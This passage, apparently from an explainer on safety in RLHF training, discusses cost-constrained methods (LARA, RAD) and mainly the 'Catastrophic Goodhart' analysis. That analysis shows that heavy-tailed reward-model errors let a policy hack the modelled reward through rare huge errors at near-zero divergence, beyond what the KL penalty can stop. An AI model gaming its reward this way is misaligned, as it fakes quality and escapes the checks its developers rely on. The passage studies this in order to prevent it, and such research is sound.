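With a GPT model as the judge, changing the weight had little effect on the ratings. The judge's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for scores from separate reward and cost models, so the judge may have been rating general quality. This is a reason to be cautious about the GPT-4 comparison in *Safe RLHF*, although the judge there was a different model.

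LARA still limits only the average cost, and its weight may be wrong if users' prompts differ from the calibration prompts. Chittepu and colleagues mention RAD, another 2026 method, which constrains the whole distribution of costs.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Divergence is also an average, so a chatbot can behave very differently from the original model on rare occasions and still incur only a small penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* when this makes the penalty ineffective. They write the modelled reward as the true quality of a response plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large errors falls more slowly than any exponential function.

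Suppose the probability of an error above t is 1/t³ under the original model. A new policy could raise the probability of errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred, which would add at least 10 to the average reward with a divergence of about 0.15. If the policy instead raised the probability of errors above a million to one in 100,000, it would also add at least 10, but the divergence would be only about 0.0003. Even with β = 1,000, the penalty would be about 0.3.

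If the error in the modelled reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high modelled reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original model, by exploiting errors that are large and rare enough. If true quality is not heavy-tailed, such a policy is hardly any better than the original. No value of β and no limit on divergence above zero then rules out hacking, because the hacking policy has almost no divergence to penalise or limit.

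If large errors are instead exponentially rare, with the probability of an error above t equal to e^−t, both of the changes above have a divergence of about 10, so the penalty grows in proportion to the gain.

Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training will find these hacking policies. With a fixed β and heavy-tailed errors, the penalised reward has no maximum, so the outcome depends on the training process, and true quality might also improve. With a limit on divergence, they think true quality would likely end up close to the original model's, but they support this only with an informal argument.

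Kwa and colleagues prove that lowering β raises average quality without limit if quality has no upper bound and the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. Without independence, this can fail. Suppose only responses of middling quality have errors, and these errors are large but light-tailed and average zero. Selecting only the responses with extremely high scores then yields middling ones. Kwa and colleagues suggest that a dependence between error and quality may explain why too much optimisation made responses worse in earlier experiments.

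They also tested two reward models and found mostly light tails, although one set of random inputs gave an ambiguous result. They searched for high-scoring strings of text for one of the models and found no way to hack it at a low divergence. Using the best string in 1 per cent of responses would have added less than 0.03 to the average reward, at a divergence of 13.35. But the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings, and other reward models may have heavier tails.

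A developer can prevent the heavy-tail problem by capping the reward for each response. Capping only a function of the average reward does not work, because a policy can approach the cap through rare, enormous errors while keeping its divergence near zero. But a cap on each response can distort the goal. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.
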